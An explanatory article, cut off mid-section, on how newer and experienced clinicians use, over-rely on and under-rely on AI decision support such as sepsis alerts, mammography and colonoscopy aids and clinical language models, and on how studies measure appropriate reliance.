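# How newer and experienced clinicians use, over-rely on and ignore AI decision support

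## What clinical prediction models show and who acts on it

AI decision support is software that gives a doctor or nurse information to help diagnose or treat a particular patient. Much of it uses clinical prediction models, which estimate the probability of a diagnosis or future event from a patient's data. The output can be a risk score, an alert, a ranked list of diagnoses, a marked image or a paragraph of written advice. The clinician still makes the decision, and can follow the output when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right.

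### From the record to the bedside

Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives at one of UC San Diego Health's two emergency departments with a cough, confusion and low blood pressure. She may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* puts the increase in mortality at 4% for each hour treatment is delayed. A nurse enters her vital signs in the electronic health record, and the laboratory adds her blood results.

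Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied a deep-learning model called COMPOSER in these two departments. It turns a patient's data into a score between 0 and 11, and a higher score means that sepsis is more likely. To act on the score, someone must first choose a threshold. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* used 6, classing scores of 6 or more as "sepsis probable" and lower scores as "sepsis possible". If a hospital set its alert at the same threshold, a score of 7 would trigger it but a score of 5 would not. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed COMPOSER to label a case "indeterminate" instead of scoring it when the data are faulty, incomplete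 or unlike those it learned from.

In San Diego, the alert appears to the nurse as an advisory in the record system. The nurse can look at the patient again and call a physician, who orders antibiotics or finds another explanation for the low blood pressure. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that each nurse received about 1.65 of these alerts a month and usually accepted them. The in-hospital death rate among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower in the five months after the launch than before it, though other changes at the hospital may account for part of the difference.

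Other hospitals deliver the same sort of score differently. Amusa and colleagues found five arrangements:

- a pop-up that the user must acknowledge before continuing;
- a score that sits on a chart or dashboard until somebody looks at it;
- a worklist of patients above the threshold;
- an alert linked to a ready-made set of orders;
- a message to a team.

At Duke University Hospital, a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch lists high-risk patients on a mobile dashboard for rapid response nurses. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, it updates the risk scores every hour and checks every five minutes for patients who meet the criteria for sepsis. A rapid response nurse may at first know the patient only from the screen, whereas a bedside nurse in San Diego has often just taken the patient's blood pressure, so the two are in different positions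 to notice a wrong output.

### Image readers and language models

Image-reading software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, a scan or live colonoscopy video, or scores the whole image, and the clinician looks again. Unlike a sepsis score, which combines many values from the record, a mark on an image points to something the clinician can inspect directly. The trial evidence of benefit is also strongest for these tools. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomized about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, computer-aided detection raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a precancerous growth, from 40.4%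 to 54.8%.

When a doctor types a question or describes a case, a language model returns possible diagnoses or a written answer. The output depends on what the doctor thought to ask and which details they included. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, a model now several generations old, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, against 74% for physicians without it. The model alone scored 92%. Newer models would presumably do better alone, but the trial's lesson is that most of the model's advantage disappeared between the screen and the physician's decision.

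Researchers have mostly tested these tools on exam-style or hypothetical questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead built a blinded evaluation from 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions.

### How widely clinicians use them

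The best recent figures for US hospitals come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analyzed a survey of 2,203 hospitals from April to October 2025 and found that 81% used some kind of AI. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* and found that 72% used at least one AI application in their practice. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) published its 2025 census in June 2026 and found that 75% of radiology departments used AI, up from 69% a year earlier.

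| Use of AI | Share reporting it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting risks for inpatients | 70% of US hospitals | Richwine and colleagues |
| Identifying high-risk outpatients | 59% of US hospitals | Richwine and colleagues |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% of US hospitals | Richwine and colleagues |
| Finding features of interest on scans | 58% of UK radiology departments | RCR |
| Clinical decision support, predictive or generative | 54% of US hospitals | Richwine and colleagues |
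| Recommending treatments | 41% of US hospitals | Richwine and colleagues |
| Summarizing research and standards of care | 39% of US physicians | AMA |
| Assistive diagnosis | 17% of US physicians | AMA |

These percentages measure different things. A hospital with one risk model on one ward counts the same as a hospital that runs twenty, and the percentages don't measure how many clinicians look at the scores. The hospital figures also don't form a clear trend. ASTP (2025), the US federal office for health information technology, reported that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into the record system in 2024, and the equivalent figure for 2025 is 57%. About seven in ten still reported predictive AI when tools outside the record system are included, so the drop isn't good evidence that hospitals are switching models off.

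Growth in the use of language models is much easier to see. According to Harvard Medical School's October 2026 news report *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, OpenEvidence had 355 active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians can use such a service on their own, so a hospital that audits only the models it has installed will miss part of the advice its staff receive.

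### Discrimination, calibration and the threshold

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. If two patients with sepsis score 9 and 5, and three without it score 7, 3 and 2, there are six possible pairs of a patient with sepsis and a patient without it. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

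Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them should develop it. If only 10 do, the model overstates the risk twofold at that level. A poorly calibrated model can still rank patients correctly. Doubling every probability from a well-calibrated model, as long as none passes 100%, makes the predictions too high but leaves the order of patients, and hence the AUROC, unchanged. A physician who treats patients whose predicted risk is above 15% would then treat people whose real risk is 8%.

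The threshold is the score at which the tool acts, for example by firing an alert. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. At a low threshold, the model flags 40 of the 50, along with 190 of the 950 others, so 17% of its 230 alerts are right. At a higher threshold, the same model flags 25 of the 50 and only 38 of the others. This makes 40% of the alerts right, but 25 patients with sepsis get no alert. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* describes a real sepsis model that flagged patients cautiously. It correctly left 98% of patients without sepsis unflagged but caught only 26% of those who had it.

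A model with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. Hundreds of US hospitals run a sepsis model from Epic, the country's largest vendor of record systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the model's second version in two ways. When each hospital stay was counted once, the AUROC was 0.86, and 14.5% of the patients flagged at a threshold of 25 had sepsis. When every prediction during the stay was counted separately, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. The second calculation is closer to what a nurse on shift experiences, so anyone judging such a tool should ask which calculation the vendor is quoting.

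### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the tool did not flag

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output in a case the clinician would have got right alone. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis that she would have made anyway has not over-relied. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct output in a case the clinician would have got wrong alone. Both definitions depend on the clinician's unaided answer, so measuring how often either happens requires a record or estimate of that answer.

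Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, produces over-reliance. The idea came to medicine from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied people flying simulated aircraft with automated aids. Some participants made errors of commission, following the aid's instructions although other instruments contradicted them. Some made errors of omission, missing events that the aid did not flag.

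Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, take the same pair of errors from an earlier review of clinical decision support and add a hypothetical case. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department enters the data of a patient with chest pain. The system gives a 76% likelihood of condition A, 13% of condition B and 11% of several others combined. She treats the patient for A, but the patient has one of the unlikely conditions, for which that treatment is dangerous. This is an error of commission, and it could happen even with a perfectly calibrated system, since about one in four patients given a 76% likelihood of A should not have it.

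An error of omission leaves less trace. In the San Diego example, it would be a woman with sepsis who scores 5, triggers no alert and waits, although the nurse would have worried about her without the alert system. The absence of an alert is also an output, equivalent to "low risk". A hospital's alert threshold therefore affects which mistakes its staff can make. Lowering it produces more false alarms that staff may act on, while raising it means that more patients trigger no alert and staff may wrongly assume they are at low risk.

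### Three meanings of experience

Holm and colleagues deliberately made their doctor junior. They suggest that overruling the system may feel to her like overruling a senior colleague who has given advice over the phone. In studies of AI and clinician experience, however, "junior" has at least three meanings.

Studies most commonly distinguish clinicians by experience level, meaning years in practice or stage of training. Another distinction is skill at the particular task, which researchers can measure by testing clinicians without the tool or approximate by counting cases. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a Polish colonoscopy study in which every physician had performed at least 2,000 procedures. The third distinction is familiarity with AI tools, from training or use.

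Data on OpenEvidence show how a clinician can have many years in practice but little experience with AI or with the question at hand. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that users with under 10 years in practice averaged 43.4 queries a month, against 29.9 for those with 20 years or more. By this measure, the newer clinicians are the more practiced AI users. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. A surgeon with 25 years in practice who asks about a diabetes drug may be close to a beginner on that question, and may also be a light user of the tool. The data cover only one company's users, and three of the study's authors work for that company, but the pattern is plausible. The AMA found that formal training varied more with where physicians worked than with their age.

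The three kinds of experience could also change reliance in different directions. Skill at the task should help a clinician spot a wrong output. Long service may do the same, or may make the clinician confident enough to dismiss correct outputs. People who know a tool well can learn where it fails, but they can also stop checking its output. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation complacency* that complacency is partly "learned carelessness", and that experts are no better protected from it than amateurs. Regular use might also lead to deskilling, in which clinicians become more familiar with the tool but less able to work without it. A study that reports only years in practice cannot separate these effects.

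### Why a deployed model needs updating

A model trained on past patients can lose accuracy as treatments, laboratory tests, record-keeping and the mix of patients change. This loss is called drift. Amusa and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic, until the model was temporarily switched off. A model can also lose accuracy when it is moved to a new hospital. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used fixed coefficients, and Sánchez cites an outside test in which its AUROC was only 0.63. In November 2022, Epic released a second version that is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for this version across four US health systems, with large differences between institutions and still a heavy load of alerts. The two versions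 were tested on different patients, so the gap between those figures is only a rough guide to the improvement. After an update, the same patient may get a 5 instead of a 7, so a nurse who had learned what a 7 usually meant has to learn the scale again.

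## How to measure over-reliance and under-reliance

The simplest way to find out what a clinician would have decided without the tool is to ask before showing the output. For each case, the researcher:

1. shows the clinician the case alone and records an answer;
2. shows the output;
3. records the clinician's final answer;
4. compares both answers and the output with the truth, which may come from a biopsy or a panel of specialists.

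Psychologists developed this design to study how people use advice from other people, and *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to AI. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) used it with 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from benign to malignant, then saw the AI's rating beside their own and could change their rating.

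### The reliance table

On a yes-or-no question, the clinician's first answer, the AI's output and the clinician's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The last two columns of this table show an invented example in which two clinicians judge the same 200 cases.

| Clinician alone | Output | Final answer | What happened | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
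| Wrong | Right | Right | Useful correction adopted | 30 | 36 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 20 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong output rejected | 18 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 12 | 6 |
| Right | Right | Right | Both right from the start | 110 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both wrong from the start | 10 | 10 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Unexplained change | 0 | 0 |
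| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Unexplained change | 0 | 0 |

Three formulas summarize it:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong outputs adopted ÷ all cases in which the clinician was right alone and the output was wrong
- Under-reliance rate = correct outputs rejected ÷ all cases in which the clinician was wrong alone and the output was right
- Net gain = (useful corrections adopted − wrong outputs adopted) ÷ all cases

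Both rates leave out cases where the clinician and the tool's output agreed at the start. Schemmer and colleagues point out that when a clinician keeps an answer the tool has just confirmed, nobody can tell whether she is relying on the tool or on herself. Their "relative AI reliance" equals 1 minus the under-reliance rate, and their "relative self-reliance" equals 1 minus the over-reliance rate. Net gain equals the change in accuracy as long as the two "unexplained change" rows are empty.

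The dermatologists adopted 82 of the 569 wrong outputs that contradicted a right answer, an over-reliance rate of 14%. They rejected 1,245 of the 1,384 outputs that would have corrected a wrong answer, an under-reliance rate of 90%. Their accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%. A hospital that measured only over-reliance would have missed how little the dermatologists gained from the tool.

### Why agreement rates are not enough

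In the invented example, the tool's output is right in 160 of the 200 cases. Working alone, each clinician is wrong in 50 of those 160 and right in 30 of the other 40, which gives 140 right answers, or 70% accuracy, against 80% for the tool. Switching to the tool's answer would correct an error in 50 cases and introduce one in 30. Clinician A makes 30 of the useful switches and 12 of the harmful ones, while clinician B makes 36 and 6.

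| Measure | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agrees with the output | 81% | 81% |
| Final answer overrides the output | 19% | 19% |
| Switches to the output after disagreeing | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 20% |
| Under-reliance rate | 40% | 28% |
| Final accuracy | 79% | 85% |
| Net gain | 9 points | 15 points |

Each clinician agrees with the output from the start in 120 cases and switches to it in 42 more, so 162 of each clinician's 200 final answers match it. An audit of agreement or overrides would find no difference between them. But B ends up more accurate than the tool, while A would have done slightly better by always following it.

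*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calculates how accurate people's final decisions can be at a given rate of agreement with an AI tool. If people agree with a 70%-accurate tool in 70% of yes-or-no cases, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. By the same calculation, 81% agreement with an 80%-accurate tool allows accuracy from 61% to 99%. Low agreement can still reveal severe neglect of a good tool, because clinicians who agree with an 80%-accurate tool in fewer than 60% of cases must be less accurate than it is. But no level of agreement proves that reliance is right. The San Diego nurses' habit of accepting sepsis alerts, for example, could reflect good alerts, automation bias or both.

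Much clinical research reports only such rates. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, 18 of which recorded what clinicians did with the outputs. Eight of the 18 measured agreement and seven measured switching. Only two studies measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong outputs. More recently, *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) developed measures of AI's influence beyond agreement and applied them to 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians.

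### Weight of advice

When the judgment is a number, such as a percentage risk, clinicians can move part of the way toward the output. Weight of advice measures how far:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose a physician puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, the model's output is 60%, and the physician settles on 30% after seeing it. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.25. A value of 0 means the physician ignored the output, 1 means they adopted it fully, and a negative value means they moved away from it.

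The ratio can be extreme or undefined when the first estimate is close or equal to the output. A physician who goes from 58% to 62% after seeing 60% scores 2, and one who started at 60% has no score because the formula divides by zero. Researchers often trim extreme values, which can hide real reactions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a pathology study, discusses an alternative that divides the size of the change by the sum of that size and the remaining distance to the output. This measure stays between 0 and 1 but doesn't show whether the physician moved toward or away from the output. For a physician who drops from 20% to 10% after seeing 60%, the weight of advice is −0.25, but the alternative gives 0.17, as if the physician had moved toward the output.

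Neither version measures whether the change was a good one. Researchers need to average the scores separately for right and wrong AI outputs, and check whether the change crossed a treatment threshold. If the threshold is 15%, a change from 10% to 20% affects the patient's care, while a change from 20% to 50% may not.

### Competing definitions of "appropriate reliance"

Researchers usually call the goal "appropriate reliance", which means following outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it and found three definitions. Ten experiments used the definition from Schemmer and colleagues. Another ten used an older definition, which counts every wrong output that a person ends up following as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake alone.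 The other two used a scheme that labels all eight rows of the table.

The choice of definition can change the result substantially. Under the older definition, the dermatologists' over-reliance rate would be 56% instead of 14%, because it also counts 543 cases in which they and the AI were both wrong from the start. Comparing rates between studies therefore requires checking the denominator of each. The eight-row scheme's label "beneficial over-reliance" can also mislead, because it means adopting a useful correction, which is the opposite of over-reliance as defined here.

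A single number is sometimes more convenient than two rates. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) includes one such measure, accuracy in only the cases where the person and the output initially disagreed. This measure separates clinician A, who scores 60%, from clinician B, who scores 75%, but it doesn't show whether A's problem is over-reliance or under-reliance.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading reliance by outcomes at all. If two patients have identical records and the same predicted risk of sepsis, but only one develops it, a nurse who responds identically to both is "right" once and "wrong" once, though nothing available to her distinguished them. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when a person follows the tool in cases where it is expected to do better than they would. This is a strong argument against blaming a clinician for one decision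 that turned out badly, but a weaker one against using rates over hundreds of cases, because clinicians who judge the same cases face the same bad luck, and because a hospital needs outcomes to learn where the tool does better.

Because of luck, nobody should expect over-reliance and under-reliance rates of zero. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people cannot detect errors that follow no pattern. If all of a tool's errors were like that, the best policy would be to follow either the clinician or the tool, whichever is more accurate on average.

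People can also rely on a tool well and still make poor decisions. In a hypothetical example from Fok and Weld, two people sort images into 1,000 categories with a tool that is right only 10% of the time, and both can tell exactly when it is right. Both rely on it nearly perfectly, but without the tool one is 80% accurate and the other 50%, so with it they reach 82% and 55%. A study should therefore report final accuracy as well as reliance rates.

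Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition mixes up how often people follow the tool with whether they follow it in the right cases. Their method can be applied to the two clinicians. Someone who adopted all 50 useful corrections and no harmful ones would reach 95% accuracy. Someone who adopted only 42 outputs, as A and B did, but chose them perfectly would reach 91%. Both clinicians therefore lose 4 points by switching too rarely. A loses another 12 points by switching in the wrong cases, and B loses 6. (The 95% is an upper limit, since it assumes that every error is detectable.)

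Telling A to trust the tool more would address only the 4 points. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Most of the lost accuracy came from people following the AI on the wrong questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations caused over-reliance, and people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this accounted for less of the loss. Guo and colleagues also measure losses in payoffs instead of counting every error equally, which matters in medicine because missing sepsis usually does more harm than giving an unnecessary dose of antibiotics.

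### What each study design distorts

Researchers can measure over-reliance using a tool's natural errors or errors they plant. A tool that errs in 5% of cases gives 10 wrong outputs in 200, and a clinician who would get three-quarters of those cases right alone has only seven or eight chances to over-rely. Planted errors provide more chances, but the result depends on where researchers put them. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed 21 eardrum images, and the AI's advice was deliberately wrong on three. Those three were hard, with unaided accuracy of 41% against 67% for the other images, and the over-reliance rate was 54%. Küper and colleagues placed their errors at random and found a rate of 14%. The two studies differ in many other ways, but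 people are probably easier to mislead on doubtful cases. Random placement has a different problem, because it can put an error on an easy case that a real model would almost never get wrong.

**How frequent the errors are.** Net gain depends on the share of outputs that are right, as a longer version of the formula makes clear:

Net gain = p × w × (1 − U) − (1 − p) × r × O

Here p is the share of outputs that are right, w is how often the clinician is wrong alone when the output is right, and r is how often the clinician is right alone when the output is wrong. U and O are the under-reliance and over-reliance rates. For clinician A this gives 0.8 × 0.3125 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.09, the same 9 points as before. If researchers made half of the outputs wrong, A would lose about 6 points and B would gain about 4, even if neither changed their behavior.

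Schemmer and colleagues tested a tool that was 86% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but they selected reviews so that half of its outputs were wrong. Participants who saw the outputs without explanations became 1.6 points less accurate, which is poor evidence of the tool's effect at its normal error rate. Leaving out planted errors distorts results in the opposite direction. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that accuracy rose from 86.2% to 90.1% with explained AI, but only on the cases that researchers had not manipulated.

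The formula can correct for an unrealistic error rate only if people behave the same way at that rate as at the real one, and they may not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied too much on highly accurate tools and too little on less accurate ones. Participants who see an error every few cases may become more careful than a clinician who sees one a month.

In seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the AI was simulated. The eardrum study also used made-up outputs, and *Automation Bias in Mammography* used a "purported AI". Simulation lets researchers choose which outputs are wrong. However, the made-up errors may not resemble a real model's, and participants have had no chance to learn where the tool fails. Such studies measure reactions to an unfamiliar tool better than they measure daily use.

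**Advice before or after the first judgment.** Asking clinicians for an unaided answer makes them think about the case before they see the tool's output, which they may not do on a busy ward. It can also anchor them, so that they stay too close to their first answer. The two-answer design therefore probably understates over-reliance and overstates under-reliance for a tool that displays its output immediately. The order can also affect accuracy. Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians were more accurate when the output came first.

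When clinicians see the output first, they give no unaided answer, so researchers compare groups. They can randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the tool, or have each clinician read half of the cases with it and half without, swapping the halves between clinicians. Suppose a group behaves like clinician A. On the 40 cases with wrong outputs, unaided clinicians make 10 errors on average and aided ones make 22. The 12 extra errors come from the 30 cases that clinicians get right unaided, so the over-reliance rate is 40%. On the other 160 cases, errors fall from 50 to 20, so the group accepted 30 of the 50 useful corrections. Both results match A's rates in the table, but they are averages, so researchers cannot use them to identify which decisions the tool changed.

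Researchers can also ask the same clinicians to read the cases twice, some time apart, but people don't always repeat their own answers. In the eardrum study, participants saw the images again in a new order. They changed 284 of 3,132 right answers (9%) to wrong ones although the output was right too. Among the dermatologists, who revised each answer immediately, this happened in 6 of 2,853 cases. If 9% of the eardrum study's contested answers also changed by chance, that would explain about 29 of its 174 apparent cases of over-reliance. A control group that reads everything twice without the tool would settle the matter. (The study's rates are approximate for another reason: its eight counts imply a final accuracy of 70%, but it reports 75%.)

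**Vignettes or live patients.** With written cases or stored images, every clinician can judge the same patients and researchers can establish the correct answer beforehand. But participants in the eardrum study had 30 seconds per still image, got the same one-line history every time, and could not test how the eardrum moved, as a physician with the right equipment can. Live studies include the interruptions, the examination and the consequences, but planting errors in them would be hard to justify, and treatment can change the outcome used to establish the correct answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) attributes conflicting findings in this field, including those on automation bias, partly to studies without a realistic context and to too little testing with the intended users. In the review by Raees and Papangelis,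 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers.

**Experience groups often have few readers.** The eardrum study's most experienced group had 34 physicians. Each saw three wrong AI outputs, and on their own they were right in 56% of those cases, so the group's over-reliance rate comes from about 57 decisions. Those decisions all concern the same three images, and even if they were independent, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. Many studies are smaller still. Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 decision-makers and excluded 222 studies for having too few.

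Comparing experts and novices is difficult even with enough readers. Skilled clinicians start with more right answers that they could change to wrong ones and fewer wrong answers to correct, and the cases they still get wrong tend to be the hardest. The over-reliance and under-reliance rates for experts and novices therefore come from different mixes of cases, even when both groups take the same test.

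### What a hospital can measure itself

A hospital's record system can usually log when an alert fired, who saw it, what they clicked and what they ordered next. Researchers can use these logs to calculate acceptance rates, override rates and response times by ward or experience level. A dismissed alert was not necessarily ignored, because a nurse may close the pop-up and still call the physician.

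If reviewers then establish the correct answer for a sample of patients, the hospital can calculate separately how often staff follow right outputs and wrong ones. Clinician A would follow 88% of right outputs and 55% of wrong ones, while B would follow 91% and 40%. The hospital could see from these rates that B is using the tool better, even without any unaided answers. The rate for wrong outputs would still overstate over-reliance, since 10 of the 22 wrong outputs that A followed matched mistakes she would have made anyway. The sample must also include patients who triggered no alert, or it will miss errors of omission.

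Measuring the over-reliance rate requires either a comparison group or an unaided answer from the clinician. Some workflows already record unaided answers, for example if radiologists save a preliminary reading before opening the AI's marks. Otherwise the hospital needs a test set of its own past cases, with reliable diagnoses and the installed model's real outputs. If the model is right 95% of the time, finding 40 wrong outputs would take about 800 ordinary cases, so it is more practical to include extra wrong outputs on purpose and then calculate the net gain using the model's true error rate. The unaided answers also measure each clinician's skill at the task, so the hospital can compare reliance by skill as well as by years in practice.

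## How newer and experienced clinicians respond to the same output

Researchers studying why AI decision support helps some clinicians more than others have examined expertise more than any other factor. In the journal version of their review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), Jackson, Brown and colleagues found that 34 of 45 studies examined expertise.

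| What the studies compared | Result | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in performance with AI | Similar for experts and non-experts | 9 |
| | Larger for non-experts | 6 |
| | Larger for experts | 2 |
| Agreement with the AI's outputs | Lower among experts | 5 |
| | No clear relation | 5 |
| Trust in the AI, or how helpful it seemed | Lower among experts | 4 |
| | No relation | 1 |

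The 2025 preprint of the same review gave different counts for agreement: four studies in which experts agreed less and seven with no clear relation. The counts for performance are the same in both versions. (They add up to 17, although the review's discussion gives the total as 16.)

Counting studies this way is crude. A study with few readers can report "no clear relation" because it was too small to detect one, and "expert" means a subspecialist in one study and any qualified doctor in another. Still, the table does not support a simple rule that newer clinicians gain more from AI, though experts do seem to trust it less.

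Reviews of single imaging tasks more often find larger gains for newer readers. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports that trainees, junior doctors and emergency physicians generally gained the most accuracy, while specialists gained less and sometimes only read faster. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* compared readers by experience in 13 studies and found the same tendency in several of them, but many of the experience groups had only one reader. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule*, the share of lung nodules found with AI rose 17.4 percentage points for junior readers and 11 points for senior readers. According to the review, these two figures should not be compared, because the senior one comes from a single study and the studies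 defined "junior" differently.

These are all average effects over cases in which the AI was mostly right, so we can't tell from them whether newer clinicians are also easier to mislead when it is wrong.

### Responses to wrong outputs

Five further studies separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. The review by Jackson and colleagues does not include them because each was too small or was published after the review's search on May 1, 2025.

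In the best-known study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. For each one, the radiologists saw a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and then chose a category themselves. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 were correct, which may have encouraged trust, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

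| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital that checked only those cases would see little difference between them. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

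Every reading came with a suggestion, so over-reliance rates can't be calculated from these figures. Even without suggestions, the very experienced readers might have done better on the 12 mammograms where the suggestion was wrong.

Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, led a later mammography study that did include unaided readings. According to AuntMinnieEurope, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in sessions at least a month apart, first without AI, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and a heatmap (a colored overlay marking the areas that influenced the model). The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

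When the advice came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 41.7% of cases and the two most experienced in 30.0%. When the advice came after their own reading, the less experienced pair changed a right answer to match it in 38.3% of cases and the more experienced pair in 28.3%. Each percentage comes from only 60 decisions by two people. The first difference is 25 decisions against 18, and one unusually trusting reader could account for it.

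With heatmaps, the least experienced pair followed wrong advice that came first in only 20.0% of cases and the most experienced pair in about one in six, nearly closing the gap between them. But the heatmap session came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice and worked with the AI once, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

**Ear infections.** The Swedish eardrum study has many more participants and an unaided answer for every image. Hedman and colleagues report, for each experience group, how many wrong outputs participants adopted for each one they rejected, and how many right outputs they rejected for each one they adopted. Those ratios convert to approximate over-reliance and under-reliance rates:

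| Experience | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 58% | 52% |
| Physicians, up to 5 years | 55% | 50% |
| Physicians, 6–10 years | 52% | 43% |
| Physicians, 11 years or more | 47% | 40% |

Students and the newest doctors most often accepted wrong AI outputs, but they also most often rejected outputs that would have corrected them, so they were not simply more obedient to the AI. The evidence is stronger for the difference in under-reliance between students and the most experienced physicians, which is based on roughly 400 decisions in one group and 180 in the other. The difference in over-reliance is based on about 77 decisions in one group and 57 in the other, and is small enough to be due to chance.

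The most experienced physicians' accuracy on the three images fell from 56% to 36% with the wrong outputs, although Hedman and colleagues conclude that these physicians "were not misled." Students' accuracy fell from 35% to 17%. The experienced physicians' drop was larger in percentage points (20 versus 18) but smaller as a share of their starting accuracy (about a third versus about half), so whether they look better or worse protected than students depends on the measure.

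**Limb X-rays.** *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones with a real model, whereas Dratsch, Pesapane and Hedman all used planted errors. The model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Each participant judged three examinations for signs of injury or disease, first alone, then with a heatmap, then with the model's yes-or-no diagnosis and its percentage confidence.

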